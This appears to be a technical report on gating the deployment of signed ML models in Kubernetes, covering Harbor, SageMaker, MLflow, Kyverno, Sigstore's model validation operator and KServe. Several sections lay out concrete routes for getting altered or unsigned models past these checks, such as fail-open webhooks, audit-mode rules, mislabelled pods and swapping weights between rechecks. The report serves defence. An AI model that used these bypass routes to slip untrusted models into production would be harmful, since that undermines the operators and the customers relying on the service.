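The setting is only a checkbox, with no field for a public key or a signer's name, so Harbor cannot tell an approved signer from a stranger. Harbor's *Implementing Content Trust* gives the impression that Harbor does more, because it says the setting allows only "verified images" to leave the project. Qi and colleagues give the same impression when they write that Harbor verifies signatures before distribution and so prevents model poisoning.

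Zoller signed an image with an unexpected key. Harbor did not block it, but Kyverno, a separate check in the cluster, did. Guo's (2023) *Proposal for harbor cosign signature verification* described the existing check as testing whether a signature exists, and proposed a stricter one that would compare the signer with a list. One maintainer liked the idea, but another replied that Harbor's developers generally did not plan to validate signatures and that other services or the client could do it.

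When Cosign adopted a new signature format, Harbor began to show newly signed artefacts as "Not Signed". *feat(cosign): Support Cosign v3 Bundle signature format* (Aloui-Ikram, 2025) fixed this by adding the new format's media type to those Harbor treats as Cosign signatures. Harbor was therefore still recognising signatures by their media type in December 2025.

Suppose an attacker steals the password of an engineer who can upload to the insurer's project:

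| What the attacker uploads | What Harbor does when a server asks for it |
|---|---|
| An altered model with no signature | Refuses |
| An altered model, signed with a key the attacker has just generated | Serves it |
| An altered model and a meaningless file labelled as a Cosign signature | Probably serves it |
| Nothing, but asks a server to run the faulty version 3, which the insurer once signed | Serves it |

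Sigstore also uses the new format for attestations, so Harbor might treat a model as signed even if all it has is a signed statement that it failed its tests.

The setting is still useful against mistakes. If a training job uploads an untested model and someone points a claims server at it, Harbor refuses the download because nobody has signed the model. The setting also gives the insurer a quick way to withdraw a model. Harbor lets users delete a signature without deleting the model, so deleting the signature on version 3 should stop further downloads of that version. An attacker with the same rights could use this to stop the claims server from downloading version 4.

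The format change could have had a similar effect by accident. The French hosting company adista describes only a missing badge in Harbor's interface, but the download rule presumably depended on the same labels as the badge. If so, an engineer who updated Cosign without updating Harbor would have produced properly signed models that no server could download. Harbor 2.15 includes the fix, and users of older versions can set Cosign to use the old format.

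To check who signed an artefact, the insurer has to verify signatures outside Harbor. Harbor's signing guide shows how to do this on the client with Notation and a policy file that lists trusted certificate authorities and signers. The sample policy has an asterisk in place of the signers' names, so it accepts anyone with a certificate from the listed authority. The insurer should replace the asterisk with its own signer. The University of Münster's *Image Validation* tells users of the university's cluster to store images in Harbor and pin their public key in a Kyverno rule.

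### Approval status in SageMaker and MLflow

Many model registries record approval as a database entry instead of a signature. Access rights protect the entry, so it is only as reliable as the people and programs that can edit it.

Amazon SageMaker, a cloud platform for building and running models, gives each registered version one of three statuses: pending manual approval, approved or rejected. Any account with permission to update the version can change the status. SageMaker doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the person who trained the model, so the insurer would have to set up permissions to ensure this.

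If a deployment request refers to the registry entry, SageMaker requires the version to be approved. But the request can instead give a container image and the storage address of the model's files. SageMaker then has no registry entry to check, so an engineer with the right permissions could deploy a rejected model. To prevent this, the insurer could let only its release pipeline create models in production, and have the pipeline accept only registry entries.

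In Amazon's template pipelines, approving a model version also starts its deployment, and changing an approved version to rejected redeploys the latest version that is still approved. This makes it easy to roll back a faulty model, but it also lets anyone who can edit the approval status put a model into production.

MLflow, a widely used open-source tool for tracking models, has a looser system. It used to assign each model version a stage, such as "Staging" or "Production", but MLflow 2.9 deprecated stages in favour of tags and aliases. A tag is free text, such as "validation_status: approved", and an alias is a movable name, such as "champion", that points to one model version.

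MLflow does not act on the tag, so a server that requests version 3 gets it even if it is tagged "rejected". Anyone who can move the "champion" alias can change which version a server using that alias loads next. Unless the operator of an MLflow server turns on logins, anyone who can reach it over the network can edit the entries.

| | Harbor's download rule | SageMaker's status | MLflow's tags and aliases |
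|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | A signature file attached to the artefact | Pending, approved or rejected | Free text, or a name that points to a version |
| Who can change it | Anyone who can upload signatures to the project or delete them | Anyone with permission to update the version | Anyone with edit rights, or everyone if logins are off |
| Whether deployment depends on it | Yes, for downloads from that project | Yes, unless the request gives the files' address | Only if the deployment script uses it |

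Harbor does not check who the signer is, so someone with the right permissions can satisfy its rule, much like an approval field. Another machine can still verify the signature without trusting Harbor, but it cannot verify an "approved" status copied from SageMaker's database using the status alone.

The insurer's approver could set the status to approved, and a separate signing service could then sign the model's digest and record the approver's name. Staff could easily search and update the status, while the deployment gate would rely on the signature.

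### What the registry cannot refuse

A registry can refuse only the requests it receives, so it doesn't control copies that servers have already downloaded. Companies have a good reason to keep such copies when models are large. Qi and colleagues recommend having Harbor trigger delivery of a model to the servers in advance, so that a new pod can load it from the local disk.

Their sample pod description uses the setting "IfNotPresent", so Kubernetes contacts the registry only if the machine has no copy. If the insurer deleted the signature on version 3, a machine that already had version 3 would still start it. With "Always" instead, Kubernetes contacts the registry each time it starts a container, though it can reuse layers it already has. This should let Harbor refuse version 3, but it would also prevent any claims server from starting while Harbor was down.

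Harbor also can't block unsigned models that servers get from elsewhere. A container can fetch its weights from Hugging Face after starting, and KServe, a system for serving models on Kubernetes, can download models from many kinds of storage. The insurer could block its servers' connections to outside sites, but an engineer could still copy an unsigned model onto a shared disk. Harbor also applies the rule separately to each project, and will serve unsigned models from any project where the box is unticked. The servers' accounts should therefore have access only to projects that enforce the rule.

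A compromised registry is a bigger problem, because an intruder with administrative control can untick the box that makes Harbor refuse unsigned artefacts. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned in 2026 that Harbor starts with a publicly known administrator password, "Harbor12345", and does not require anyone to change it. An attacker who finds the password unchanged can log in remotely and overwrite any artefact.

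Other registries have had flaws that gave attackers similar powers. *Critical Red Hat Quay Vulnerability Could Expose Private Container Images* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers could use a flaw in Red Hat's Quay registry to read private images and overwrite repositories. *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw That Let One User Push Images* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in Docker Hub, the main public registry for container images, that let one user upload images as another. Docker found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

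A claims server or the cluster that starts it can refuse an altered model even if an intruder has taken over Harbor. Either one can check the model's signature against a stored copy of the insurer's public key.

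## Kyverno: signature rules at the Kubernetes entry point and how they fail

Kyverno is an open-source policy engine for Kubernetes. The insurer would install it in its cluster and give it rules, such as "start a container only if our approver signed its image". Unlike Harbor's checkbox, a Kyverno rule names the signer, and it can cover images from any registry.

Kyverno works through webhooks, which are addresses that Kubernetes calls during admission control.

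### From request to decision

Korczynski and Korczynski (2023), in *Kyverno 2023 Security Audit Report*, set out how Kubernetes handles a request, and Kyverno's *Verify Images* describes the signature check. If someone asks for a pod with the image "claims-server:v4", the steps are:

1. **Request.** Kubernetes checks who is asking and whether they may create pods, then forwards the pod's description to Kyverno.
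2. **Rule match.** Kyverno looks for signature rules that cover the image's address. If there are none, it doesn't look for a signature.
3. **Signature lookup.** Kyverno asks the registry which digest the tag "v4" currently stands for and fetches the signatures on that digest.
4. **Identity check.** Kyverno verifies the signature with the public key in the rule. For a Sigstore signature, it compares the signer's identity and login provider with those in the rule.
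5. **Replacement of the tag.** Kyverno changes "claims-server:v4" in the description to "claims-server@sha256:8f1d…" and marks the image as verified.
6. **Decision.** Kubernetes sends the changed description back to Kyverno, which confirms that every covered image has the mark and a digest. If one doesn't, Kubernetes refuses the pod.

Kyverno receives each request twice because Kubernetes lets webhooks change a request before it lets them accept or reject it. Step 5 makes the server download the digest that Kyverno checked, even if somebody has since moved the tag.

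Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* describes the newer of its two rule formats. The insurer's rule might look like this, with the key left out:

```
kind: ImageValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: signed-by-approver
spec:
  validationActions: [Deny]
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - apiGroups: ['']
        apiVersions: [v1]
        resources: [pods]
        operations: [CREATE, UPDATE]
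  matchImageReferences:
    - glob: 'harbor.insurer.example/*'
  validationConfigurations:
    mutateDigest: true
  attestors:
    - name: approver
      cosign:
        key:
          data: (the approver's public key)
  validations:
    - expression: >-
        images.containers.map(image,
        verifyImageSignatures(image, [attestors.approver]))
        .all(e, e > 0)
      message: the approver must sign every image
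```

The "glob" line selects every image in the insurer's Harbor registry, and "mutateDigest" makes Kyverno replace tags with digests. The expression near the end requires each container's image to have at least one valid signature from the approver. "Deny" makes Kubernetes refuse a pod that fails this check.

### A signed model refused for its licence

A pod's description can also name a model image as a volume, a folder that Kubernetes attaches to the containers. A rule can then check the model itself, but it still can't check a model that the container downloads after starting.

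Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, built such a rule for a cluster with no outside connection. It admits a model image only if:

- the image comes from one internal registry and the request gives its digest;
- the operator's key signed it;
- it has a bill of materials signed with the same key;
- the bill declares one of two permitted licences, Apache 2.0 or MIT.

A bill of materials lists what a piece of software or a model contains, including the licences. In the demonstration, the cluster refused a correctly signed model because its bill of materials declared GPL version 3 as the only licence. The GPL requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code, which some companies want to avoid.

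Mikhalev's tests submit seven pods on every run, one that the cluster should admit and six that it should refuse. They also check the reason for each refusal, because a rule with a typing error might refuse every bad model for the wrong reason. In a run on 18 October 2026, the unsigned model and the model signed by a stranger both failed the signature condition, while the model without a bill failed the third condition.

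The licence condition requires only one permitted licence, so a bill that listed both MIT and the GPL would pass. It also relies on the operator to list the right licence.

### Rules that let unsigned images through

The *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide* (2026), which the security consultancy ControlPlane produced with the CNCF, lists 13 threats to clusters that use Kyverno and rates six as high. It concludes that the most significant risks often come from misconfiguration rather than bugs. ControlPlane derived the threats from two example set-ups with deliberate mistakes, so the guide cannot show how common each mistake is.

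If Kyverno doesn't respond in time, Kubernetes follows a setting called failurePolicy. "Fail" rejects the request, while "Ignore" lets it continue without Kyverno's checks, which is known as failing open. With "Ignore", an attacker who can crash or overload Kyverno can run unsigned images until Kyverno recovers. The setting also matters when Kyverno is healthy but cannot reach the registry that holds the signatures.

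Teams often choose "Ignore" while introducing Kyverno, but it can also take effect without anyone choosing it. If an administrator turns off automatic webhook updates, Kyverno creates its webhooks with "Ignore" by default. Another start-up option forces "Ignore" on every rule, whatever the rule specifies. ControlPlane recommends using "Fail" in production and checking regularly for settings that have drifted. It also recommends running three copies of Kyverno's admission controller instead of the default single copy, with an alert if they go down.

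Kyverno doesn't block unsigned images if its rules are left in audit mode, which records violations but lets the pods start. Audit mode is the default for rules in the older format that don't specify an action, and most of Kyverno's sample rules use it to avoid disrupting new users. A team may see its rules installed and reports coming in, and assume that Kyverno is blocking unsigned images. The team can fix this by explicitly setting the action to block after a fixed trial period. This doesn't stop pods that are already running, so the team should also work through the violations in the existing reports.

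**Uncovered registries.** The insurer's rule covers only its own Harbor registry, so if an engineer asks for an image from Docker Hub, no signature rule matches and Kyverno lets the image in. A list of images to skip can have the same effect if its patterns are too broad. ControlPlane recommends regularly comparing the rules with all the registries in use. The insurer could also add a rule that refuses images from every registry except its own, which would be easier to maintain.

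Sigstore's own admission controller has different defaults. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, the controller rejects any image that matches no rule. But it checks only the namespaces (named sections of a cluster) that someone has labelled for it, so a team that forgets the label gets no protection there.

Kyverno can exempt particular workloads from a rule if administrators turn this feature on. Unless they also restrict exceptions to one namespace, a developer with edit rights in another namespace may be able to exempt their own workloads. A 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-48921, let users bypass rules in namespaces they did not own.

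Exceptions are also hard to notice. Kyverno's reports list an exempted pod as "skip", or as "pass" if the exception is configured that way, and an earlier violation can disappear at the next scan. ControlPlane recommends accepting exceptions from a single namespace that the platform team controls. Each exception should specify the exact workload and rule, have an expiry date where possible, and go through review.

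Companies often store their Kyverno rules in a registry and copy them to each cluster. If nobody signs the rules, an attacker who can write to that registry could change "Deny" to "Audit" and wait for the clusters to pick up the new version. It's worse if the account that uploads images can also upload rules, because someone who took over the build system could then upload a malicious image and a rule that admits it. The remedy is to sign the rules, have each cluster verify them before applying them, and use separate accounts for images and rules.

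### The settings that Kyverno cannot guard

Kubernetes decides which requests to send to Kyverno by reading two settings objects, ValidatingWebhookConfiguration and MutatingWebhookConfiguration. Someone who can edit these objects can delete them, exclude pods, redirect the requests to another server, or set the time limit so low that checks fail. Failed checks let every pod through if the failure policy is "Ignore". None of this requires full administrator rights or any change to the signature rule.

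If the insurer wrote a Kyverno rule to refuse such edits, the rule would never run, because Kubernetes does not send changes to these settings to any webhook. If it did, a faulty webhook that rejected every request would also block its own removal, and the administrators could be unable to repair the cluster.

Kubernetes therefore has to provide the protection. ControlPlane recommends letting only the platform team edit the settings and sending an alert whenever anyone changes them. It also suggests rules that Kubernetes evaluates itself, without calling a webhook, but considers tight permissions more reliable.

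By default, Kyverno also skips requests in its own namespace, because otherwise a crashed copy might need Kyverno's approval to restart. Anyone who can create pods in that namespace can therefore run an unsigned image. Administrators can remove the exemption, but they may then have to restart Kyverno by hand after an outage. A company that keeps the exemption should limit access to the namespace as strictly as access to the webhook settings.

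### Three flaws in the check itself

A correctly configured deployment gate can still fail because of a bug. Three past flaws in Kyverno weakened its signature check, and upgrading fixes all of them. Each has a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws.

Kyverno (2022) describes CVE-2022-47633, which affected versions 1.8.3 and 1.8.4. During a single check, Kyverno looked up the same tag in the registry twice without ensuring that both lookups returned the same digest. A malicious registry or proxy could therefore get an unsigned image past a rule that required signatures. OSV's *CVE-2022-47633* (2022), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates its severity 8.1 out of 10.

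Ben Hirschberg of the security company ARMO reported the flaw on 14 December 2022. Version 1.8.5, released a week later, fixed it by looking up the tag only once and using that result throughout. A rule allowing only trusted registries would have blocked a malicious proxy, but not an attacker who had taken over a trusted registry.

This flaw is an example of the check-then-use gap. According to Chainguard, the most reliable remedy is for developers to replace tags with digests in their configuration before deploying. Even then, another webhook might add a container to the pod after the signature check, so the check should run after all such changes.

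The 2023 audit by the security firm Ada Logics found a related flaw, CVE-2023-47630. NVD's *CVE-2023-47630 Detail* explains that an attacker who had taken over a registry could control the digest of the image that Kyverno's users received. The flaw did not affect users who already referred to images by digest. OSV's *CVE-2023-47630* (2023) rates its severity at 7.1.

Korczynski and Korczynski trace several of the audit's findings to a failure to validate what a registry sends back. Four other flaws let a registry stall or crash Kyverno, for example with a signature file too large for the machine's memory. If Kyverno fails open, a crash can have the same result as a forged image. The project fixed the reported flaws before the audit ended.

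CVE-2025-29778 was a flaw in how Kyverno checked the signer's identity. A rule for Sigstore signatures can give the exact identity or a pattern, such as "any workflow in our company's repositories". CIRCL's *GHSA-46MP-8W32-6G94* (2025) explains that Kyverno compared only the exact fields and ignored the patterns. If a rule identified signers only by pattern, Kyverno could therefore have accepted a stranger's signature.

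OSV's *CVE-2025-29778* (2025) lists versions 1.13.0 to 1.13.5 as affected and 1.13.6 as fixed. Its severity score is 5.8, partly because the scoring assumes an attacker who already has high privileges. That seems low for a company that relies on patterns, since the rule would look correct and still refuse unsigned images. A test with an image signed by a stranger, like the one Mikhalev runs, would probably have revealed the problem.

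### Checking thousands of pods

Writing a rule is easier than keeping the check fast and reliable in a large cluster. The financial technology company Block built its own check on Open Policy Agent, another policy engine. Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* explains that the company already ran Open Policy Agent in production and did not want a product priced per machine or a second admission controller that could fail.

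The gate first has to find the images. They are easy to locate in a pod's description, but people usually create pods through other objects, such as a Deployment, which keeps a number of identical pods running, or a CronJob, which starts a pod on a schedule. Each type of object has the image names at a different depth, and Kubernetes add-ons can introduce new types.

Block checks only pods, because every other workload type eventually creates them. This is simpler, but it can confuse developers because Kubernetes accepts the Deployment and the refusal comes only when it tries to create the pods. Sigstore's controller also checks the higher-level objects by default, so the developer sees the error immediately. Kyverno can extend its pod rules to those objects automatically.

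The number of lookups is a bigger problem. If the insurer starts 40 copies of its claims server, each with the same three images, the gate has to make 120 checks within seconds. Each check requires a call to the registry and, at Block, another to Amazon's key service. Both limit how many calls they accept, and Block warns that without caching the gate could "throttle itself into an outage".

Caching earlier results could reduce the 120 checks to three. But if all 40 pods arrive together, each request may find the cache empty and call the registry anyway, a problem known as a thundering herd. The gate can avoid this by making one call for each image while the other requests wait for the result.

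Block gives its gate ten seconds to check all of a pod's images. The gate checks them in parallel, so the total time is close to the time for the slowest image.

Kyverno caches successful signature checks for 60 minutes by default, so if the insurer withdraws a faulty version by deleting its signature in Harbor, Kyverno may keep approving that version for up to an hour. Changing the rule makes Kyverno check again, so in an emergency, editing the rule would be quicker than waiting.

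Block also stores definite failures, such as a missing signature, for up to an hour. An engineer who signs an image after a refusal may therefore have to wait before the gate accepts it. Block does not store temporary failures, such as a registry too busy to respond, because the next attempt may succeed.

### Whether to fail closed

The choice between failing open and failing closed determines what happens to the insurer in each of these cases:

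| What happens | Fail open ("Ignore") | Fail closed ("Fail") |
|---|---|---|
| Kyverno crashes | New pods start unchecked | No new pods start until Kyverno recovers |
| Kyverno cannot reach Harbor to fetch a signature | Pods can start unchecked if the machine already has the image | New pods wait for Harbor, unless Kyverno has a stored result |
| A large release makes checks too slow | Some pods start unchecked | Some pods start late, after Kubernetes tries again |
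| An attacker overloads Kyverno | The attacker can run an unsigned image | The attacker can only block new pods |

ControlPlane notes that if Kyverno is set to fail closed and then fails, the cluster could be unable to create any new resources. Pods that are already running keep going, but Kubernetes can't replace any that crash. If the only copy of Kyverno is on the same machine as the claims server and that machine fails, the claims server can't come back until Kyverno does.

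Running more copies reduces this risk. If a single copy is down 1% of the time, the insurer would have no working gate for about 88 hours a year. If three copies fail independently, all of them would be down at once 0.01³ of the time, or about half a minute a year. The real figure would be higher because some failures, such as a bad upgrade or an outage at Harbor, would affect all three.

Failing closed is the better choice for the claims service. A few hours without new pods would delay some claims, and staff could sort the urgent ones by hand. A malicious model could approve fraudulent claims or leak customers' letters, and the insurer might not notice for months.

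The argument for failing closed is weaker for the programs that keep the cluster running, because if they cannot start, nobody can repair anything else. Block's gate generally fails closed but can fail open in the namespaces for system programs, and staff get an alert when that happens. This seems a sensible compromise as long as few people can create pods in those namespaces.

The insurer also needs a way to deploy urgent repairs, like the emergency override on Google's Borg. If a repair merely lacks a signature, a narrow Kyverno exception would work, but Kyverno has to be running to apply it. If Kyverno is down, an administrator has to edit the webhook settings to let the repair through. At least one administrator must therefore keep access to those settings, and anyone with that access can also turn off the signature check.

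## Sigstore's model validation operator: checking a model before its server starts

A Kyverno rule can check a model that a pod loads as an image, but many companies keep their models as ordinary files on shared storage. Sigstore's model validation operator checks those files just before the program that uses them starts. In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that runs in the cluster and automates a task for its administrators. This one runs the OMS verification that an NGC customer would otherwise run by hand. Red Hat includes it in Trusted Artifact Signer, its signing product for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes.

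### From label to running server

Suppose the insurer keeps its claims model on a volume. An administrator first creates a ModelValidation resource, a settings object that gives the location of the model and its signature and the signer to accept:

```
kind: ModelValidation
metadata:
  name: claims-check
  namespace: claims
spec:
  config:
    sigstoreConfig:
      certificateIdentity: approver@insurer.example
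      certificateOidcIssuer: (the login provider's address)
  model:
    path: /data/claims-model
    signaturePath: /data/claims-model/model.sig
```

Whoever deploys the claims server then adds a label, a short tag with a name and a value, to the pod's description:

```
labels:
  validation.ml.sigstore.dev/ml: claims-check
```

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, the launch post, describes what happens next:

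1. Someone asks Kubernetes to create the pod, and Kubernetes sends the description to the operator's webhook.
2. The operator sees the label, finds the resource and adds an init container to the description. This is a preliminary container that has to finish successfully before the pod's main containers start.
3. Kubernetes admits the pod and assigns it to a machine, which attaches the volume.
4. The init container verifies the files with the model-signing tool.
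5. If the check passes, the claims server starts. If it fails, the init container exits with an error and the server stays off.

The init container reads the same volume as the server. This avoids the problem with NVIDIA's NIM containers, where the customer verifies one copy of the model and the container loads another. But the server can still load a different model from the one named in the resource. If the server's settings point to /data/test-model, the operator verifies the claims model and the server loads the test model. Putting only one model on each volume would make this mistake harder to make.

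### Admitted first, blocked afterwards

Kyverno can refuse an unsigned image at admission because the signature is a small file in a registry. The operator's webhook can't check a model at that point because it receives only the pod's description, and the machine attaches the volume holding the model after admission. A large model would also take too long to read, since Kubernetes waits at most 30 seconds for a webhook and reading 140 gigabytes at 2 gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds.

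In *Evaluate admission controller design for Kubernetes verification of models*, the developer font calls the operator's approach "more asynchronous" than that of Policy Controller, Sigstore's admission controller. Policy Controller rejects an unsigned container image as soon as the request arrives.

When an engineer deploys an altered model with the operator in place, Kubernetes still reports that it has created the pod. The failure appears later, in the pod's status and the init container's log. The blocked pod keeps its place on the machine, including any AI chips reserved for it. If the pod belongs to a Deployment, Kubernetes keeps retrying the init container at growing intervals, so a few bad models could tie up expensive hardware. But the retries also let the server start without a new deployment once someone restores the correct files.

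An init container cannot run until Kubernetes has admitted the pod, so two of Red Hat's descriptions cannot be literally true. Red Hat's *Administration Guide* says that if validation fails, "the pod admission is denied", and its product catalogue says that only verified models are admitted into the cluster. Staff who watched only for refused requests would miss every model that failed validation.

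### Four pods

Suppose the insurer submits four pods to the same cluster:

| Pod | At admission | Init container | Claims server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, good model | Admitted, with an init container added | Passes | Starts |
| Labelled, one weight altered | Admitted, with an init container added | Fails, because a digest differs | Does not start |
| Labelled, no signature file | Admitted, with an init container added | Fails, because there is no file at the signature path | Does not start |
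| Unlabelled, any model | Admitted unchanged | None | Starts |

Sigstore's project guide, *Model Validation Controller*, gives "the manifests do not match" as the error for an altered model. The project also supplies an example pod that should fail, which is useful for testing a new installation.

The operator checks only pods that carry its label, so an engineer can bypass the check by forgetting the line that adds it. The label is also easy to put in the wrong place. In a Deployment, it has to go in the pod template, because a label on the Deployment itself is not applied to the pods.

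### Making the label compulsory

To close this gap, the insurer needs another rule that refuses unlabelled pods. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (Ayushi and Sharma, 2026), a conference talk by two Red Hat engineers, combines the operator with Kyverno policies that block workloads referring to unsigned models.

Kubernetes can also enforce such a rule itself, through a feature called ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, part of the documentation for a tool that adjusts how many pods are running, lists the feature as stable since Kubernetes 1.30. For the namespace that holds its claims servers, the insurer's rule could include:

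```
validations:
  - expression: >-
      has(object.metadata.labels) &&
      'validation.ml.sigstore.dev/ml' in object.metadata.labels &&
      object.metadata.labels['validation.ml.sigstore.dev/ml']
        == 'claims-check'
    message: claims servers must use claims-check
```

Kubernetes would now refuse the unlabelled pod at admission. The rule requires the exact name because an engineer could otherwise create a second ModelValidation resource, list themselves as the signer and point the label to it. For the same reason, only the platform team should be able to edit claims-check.

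A pod's label shows that someone requested a check, but not that the operator added one. Sigstore uses an "ignore" label to exempt the operator's own namespace, and anyone who put that label on the claims namespace would turn off the check there. The unchecked pods would keep their own labels and so still satisfy the rule above.

A stricter rule would also require the init container. Kubernetes evaluates these policies after webhooks make their changes, so the rule can look for the container in the final description. In Sigstore's example, the container is named "model-validation". The rule should also check the container's image and arguments, or an engineer could satisfy it with a container of that name that does nothing.

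The pod's description can also loosen the check. Annotations, which are notes attached to a pod, override the resource's settings on which files to ignore. If an engineer sets the annotation `ignore-unsigned-files` to "true", the check passes even if someone has added an unsigned loader.py to the model's folder. This undermines the separation between approver and deployer, so the insurer's rule should reject such annotations unless the platform team has approved them.

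### Trust settings stored beside the model

A company that runs a private copy of Sigstore has to give the init container a file with the public keys of its signing services. Red Hat's procedure typically copies this file to the same volume as the model and the signature.

An attacker who can write to that volume could replace all three. The new trust file could name the attacker's certificate authority, which could issue a certificate containing the approver's email address. The check would then probably pass, because the resource pins the address and login provider but takes the authority's keys from the file. NGC customers face a similar problem if they download NVIDIA's certificate along with the model. The insurer should keep the trust file on a separate volume that people who upload models cannot change.

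### What changed by 2026

The launch post covered version 1.0.1 and described the operator as alpha software, an early version still under heavy development. Red Hat's *Trusted Artifact Signer components and version numbers* lists version 1.1.1 of the operator in release 1.4 of the product.

**Maturity.** Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:4276* (2026) announced the operator in March 2026 as a Technology Preview for OpenShift 4.16 to 4.21. Release 1.4 moves Policy Controller to general availability but keeps model signing and verification as a preview (Red Hat, *Introduction*). Previews may be incomplete, and Red Hat does not recommend them for production (Red Hat, *Technology previews*).

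Sigstore still calls the operator a proof of concept. One of its known limitations is that it does not check a ModelValidation resource for mistakes when someone creates it, so a typo in the model's path would probably go unnoticed until a pod failed to start.

The operator no longer limits each namespace to one resource. The label's value used to be "true", and the operator looked for the namespace's only resource. The value is now the resource's name, so the insurer could keep its claims and fraud models in one namespace with a different approver for each. A resource still cannot cover pods in other namespaces.

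The first part of the label changed too, from `validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml` to `validation.ml.sigstore.dev/ml`. If the insurer had followed the launch post and then upgraded, the new version would probably treat pods with the old label as unlabelled and let them start unchecked. It would be sensible to search for old labels before upgrading.

The operator still checks only model files on a mounted volume, which can be a cloud storage bucket mounted as a folder. It does not check any model the server downloads after the init container has finished. Red Hat also documents a command-line tool that can sign and verify models in an image registry, but someone has to run it, so it does not block a deployment by itself.

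Adding the label to a claims server that is already running has no effect until a new pod replaces it, because Kubernetes does not let anyone add an init container to an existing pod. This holds even though Red Hat's guide describes the webhook as intercepting updates to pods as well as their creation. If the insurer adds the label to a Deployment's template instead, Kubernetes replaces the pods and the operator checks the new ones.

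### Rechecking a running server

The init container normally runs once for each pod. If the claims server crashes, Kubernetes usually restarts the server's container in the same pod without running the init container again. The server then reloads the model from the volume, including any changes someone has made since the check.

The 2026 documentation adds an optional mode called continuous validation. In this mode, the checking container keeps running as a sidecar, a helper container beside the main one, and repeats the check at a set interval, which is ten minutes in Red Hat's example.

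When a recheck fails, the sidecar logs the error and keeps running, but its status changes to "not ready". Kubernetes then normally stops sending requests to the pod through the service's shared address, but it does not stop the server. A claims server that waits for requests would become idle, but one that fetches claims from a queue could keep processing them with an altered model. The insurer would need an alert for failed rechecks and a procedure for stopping the affected pods.

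Rechecks can also miss a change that an attacker reverses quickly:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | A recheck passes |
| 12:01 | An attacker replaces the weights on the volume |
| 12:02 | The attacker crashes the server, which restarts and loads the altered weights |
| 12:05 | The attacker restores the original file |
| 12:10 | The next recheck passes |

The sidecar reads the files on disk, not the server's memory, so the altered model keeps running. Even if the attacker had left the altered file in place, the recheck would have failed only at 12:10, eight minutes after the server loaded it. Preventing the change is more reliable than detecting it later. The insurer could let only its release job write to the volume and give the claims servers read-only access.

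Frequent rechecks of large models require a lot of storage bandwidth. If 40 servers each reread a 140-gigabyte model every ten minutes, the shared storage has to deliver 5,600 gigabytes in 600 seconds, or about 9.3 gigabytes a second. With hourly rechecks, the average falls to about 1.6 gigabytes a second. Sigstore suggests longer intervals for production, such as ten minutes or one hour.

Before relying on this mode, the insurer should test whether the server waits for the initial check. Kubernetes waits for an ordinary init container to finish before it starts the next container. It waits for a sidecar only to start, unless the sidecar has a startup probe, a test that must succeed first. Sigstore's guide mentions a readiness probe, which does not delay the main container. The insurer could deploy a deliberately altered model and see whether the server starts.

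### The proposed link to Policy Controller

Sigstore hopes to connect model verification to Policy Controller, so that a cluster could reject an unsigned or altered model before admitting the pod. font lists three changes that could help:

- a version of the signing library in Go, the language of many Kubernetes tools, so that the controller could call it directly instead of starting a separate Python program;
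- a storage access service, which would let the controller read models during admission;
- standard OCI packaging for models.

A Go version, *model transparency go*, now exists, but Sigstore's roadmap leaves open whether the operator will join Policy Controller or remain separate. They are still separate components in Red Hat's release 1.4.

OCI packaging looks like the most practical option for large models, because the controller would only have to verify a small signed manifest. A company that already packages its models this way can now refuse unsigned ones at admission with a Kyverno rule like Mikhalev's.

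A storage access service would suit companies that keep their models on volumes, but it would not remove the 30-second limit. For a large model, the service would probably have to compute the digests before the request arrived, and someone could then change the files before the server started.

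## KServe: checking models that are downloaded after admission

Neither a Kyverno rule nor Sigstore's operator checks a model that a pod downloads after admission. KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes, often delivers models this way.

Suppose the insurer moves its claims model to KServe. An engineer writes an InferenceService, a settings object that gives the model's address, such as s3://insurer-models/claims/v4 for a folder in Amazon's storage service. The pod then starts in four steps:

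1. KServe's webhook adds an init container, called the storage initializer, to the pod's description.
2. Kubernetes completes its admission checks and assigns the pod to a machine.
3. The storage initializer downloads the model into a temporary folder that the pod's containers share.
4. The storage initializer exits, and the model server loads the files.

At step 2, a Kyverno rule can verify the container images of the storage initializer and the model server, but the model appears only as an address among the initializer's arguments. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Georgii Kliukovkin, an independent researcher who contributes code to KServe, describes how an attacker could exploit this by breaking into the storage, pointing a model hub's revision at different files or intercepting the connection. In each case, the pod would start normally and serve the wrong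 model.

According to KServe, the storage initializer can log in to protected storage and use custom certificates for secure connections, but its listed capabilities do not include a signature check. A login and a secure connection help the pod reach the right folder, but they don't establish who put the files there.

Keeping the model out of the server's container image makes sense because models are large, and companies often have a different team retrain them on a different schedule from the serving software.

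### Four delivery paths

KServe can also take models from an image registry. Its older method, called modelcar, packs the model into a container image and runs that image as a sidecar, whose files the model server can read.

A newer method uses image volumes, which attach the contents of an image to a pod as a read-only folder. Kubernetes (2024) introduced them as an experimental feature in version 1.31, partly to support AI. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639*, the feature's design document, lists keeping a model separate from the program that runs it as one use. The feature became stable in version 1.36, and Kliukovkin wrote the code that lets KServe use it.

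He also wrote a method for older clusters, in which the storage initializer downloads the model directly from the registry. KServe's developers were still reviewing that code in July 2026.

| Path | Start of the address | Who fetches the model | Cached on the machine? | Can admission tie the reference to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar | oci:// | The container runtime, the software that fetches and runs images | Yes | Yes |
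| Image volume | oci+native:// | Kubernetes' agent on the machine, through the container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Registry download | oci+fetch:// | The storage initializer | No | No |
| Storage service or model hub | s3://, gs:// or hf:// | The storage initializer | No, by default | No |

The two "yes" answers in the last column hold only if the image is referenced by digest. If Kyverno verifies the signature on digest 8f1d…, the container runtime fetches the image with that digest and rejects anything else. A storage address such as s3://insurer-models/claims/v4 contains no digest, so the storage initializer accepts whatever files it finds there.

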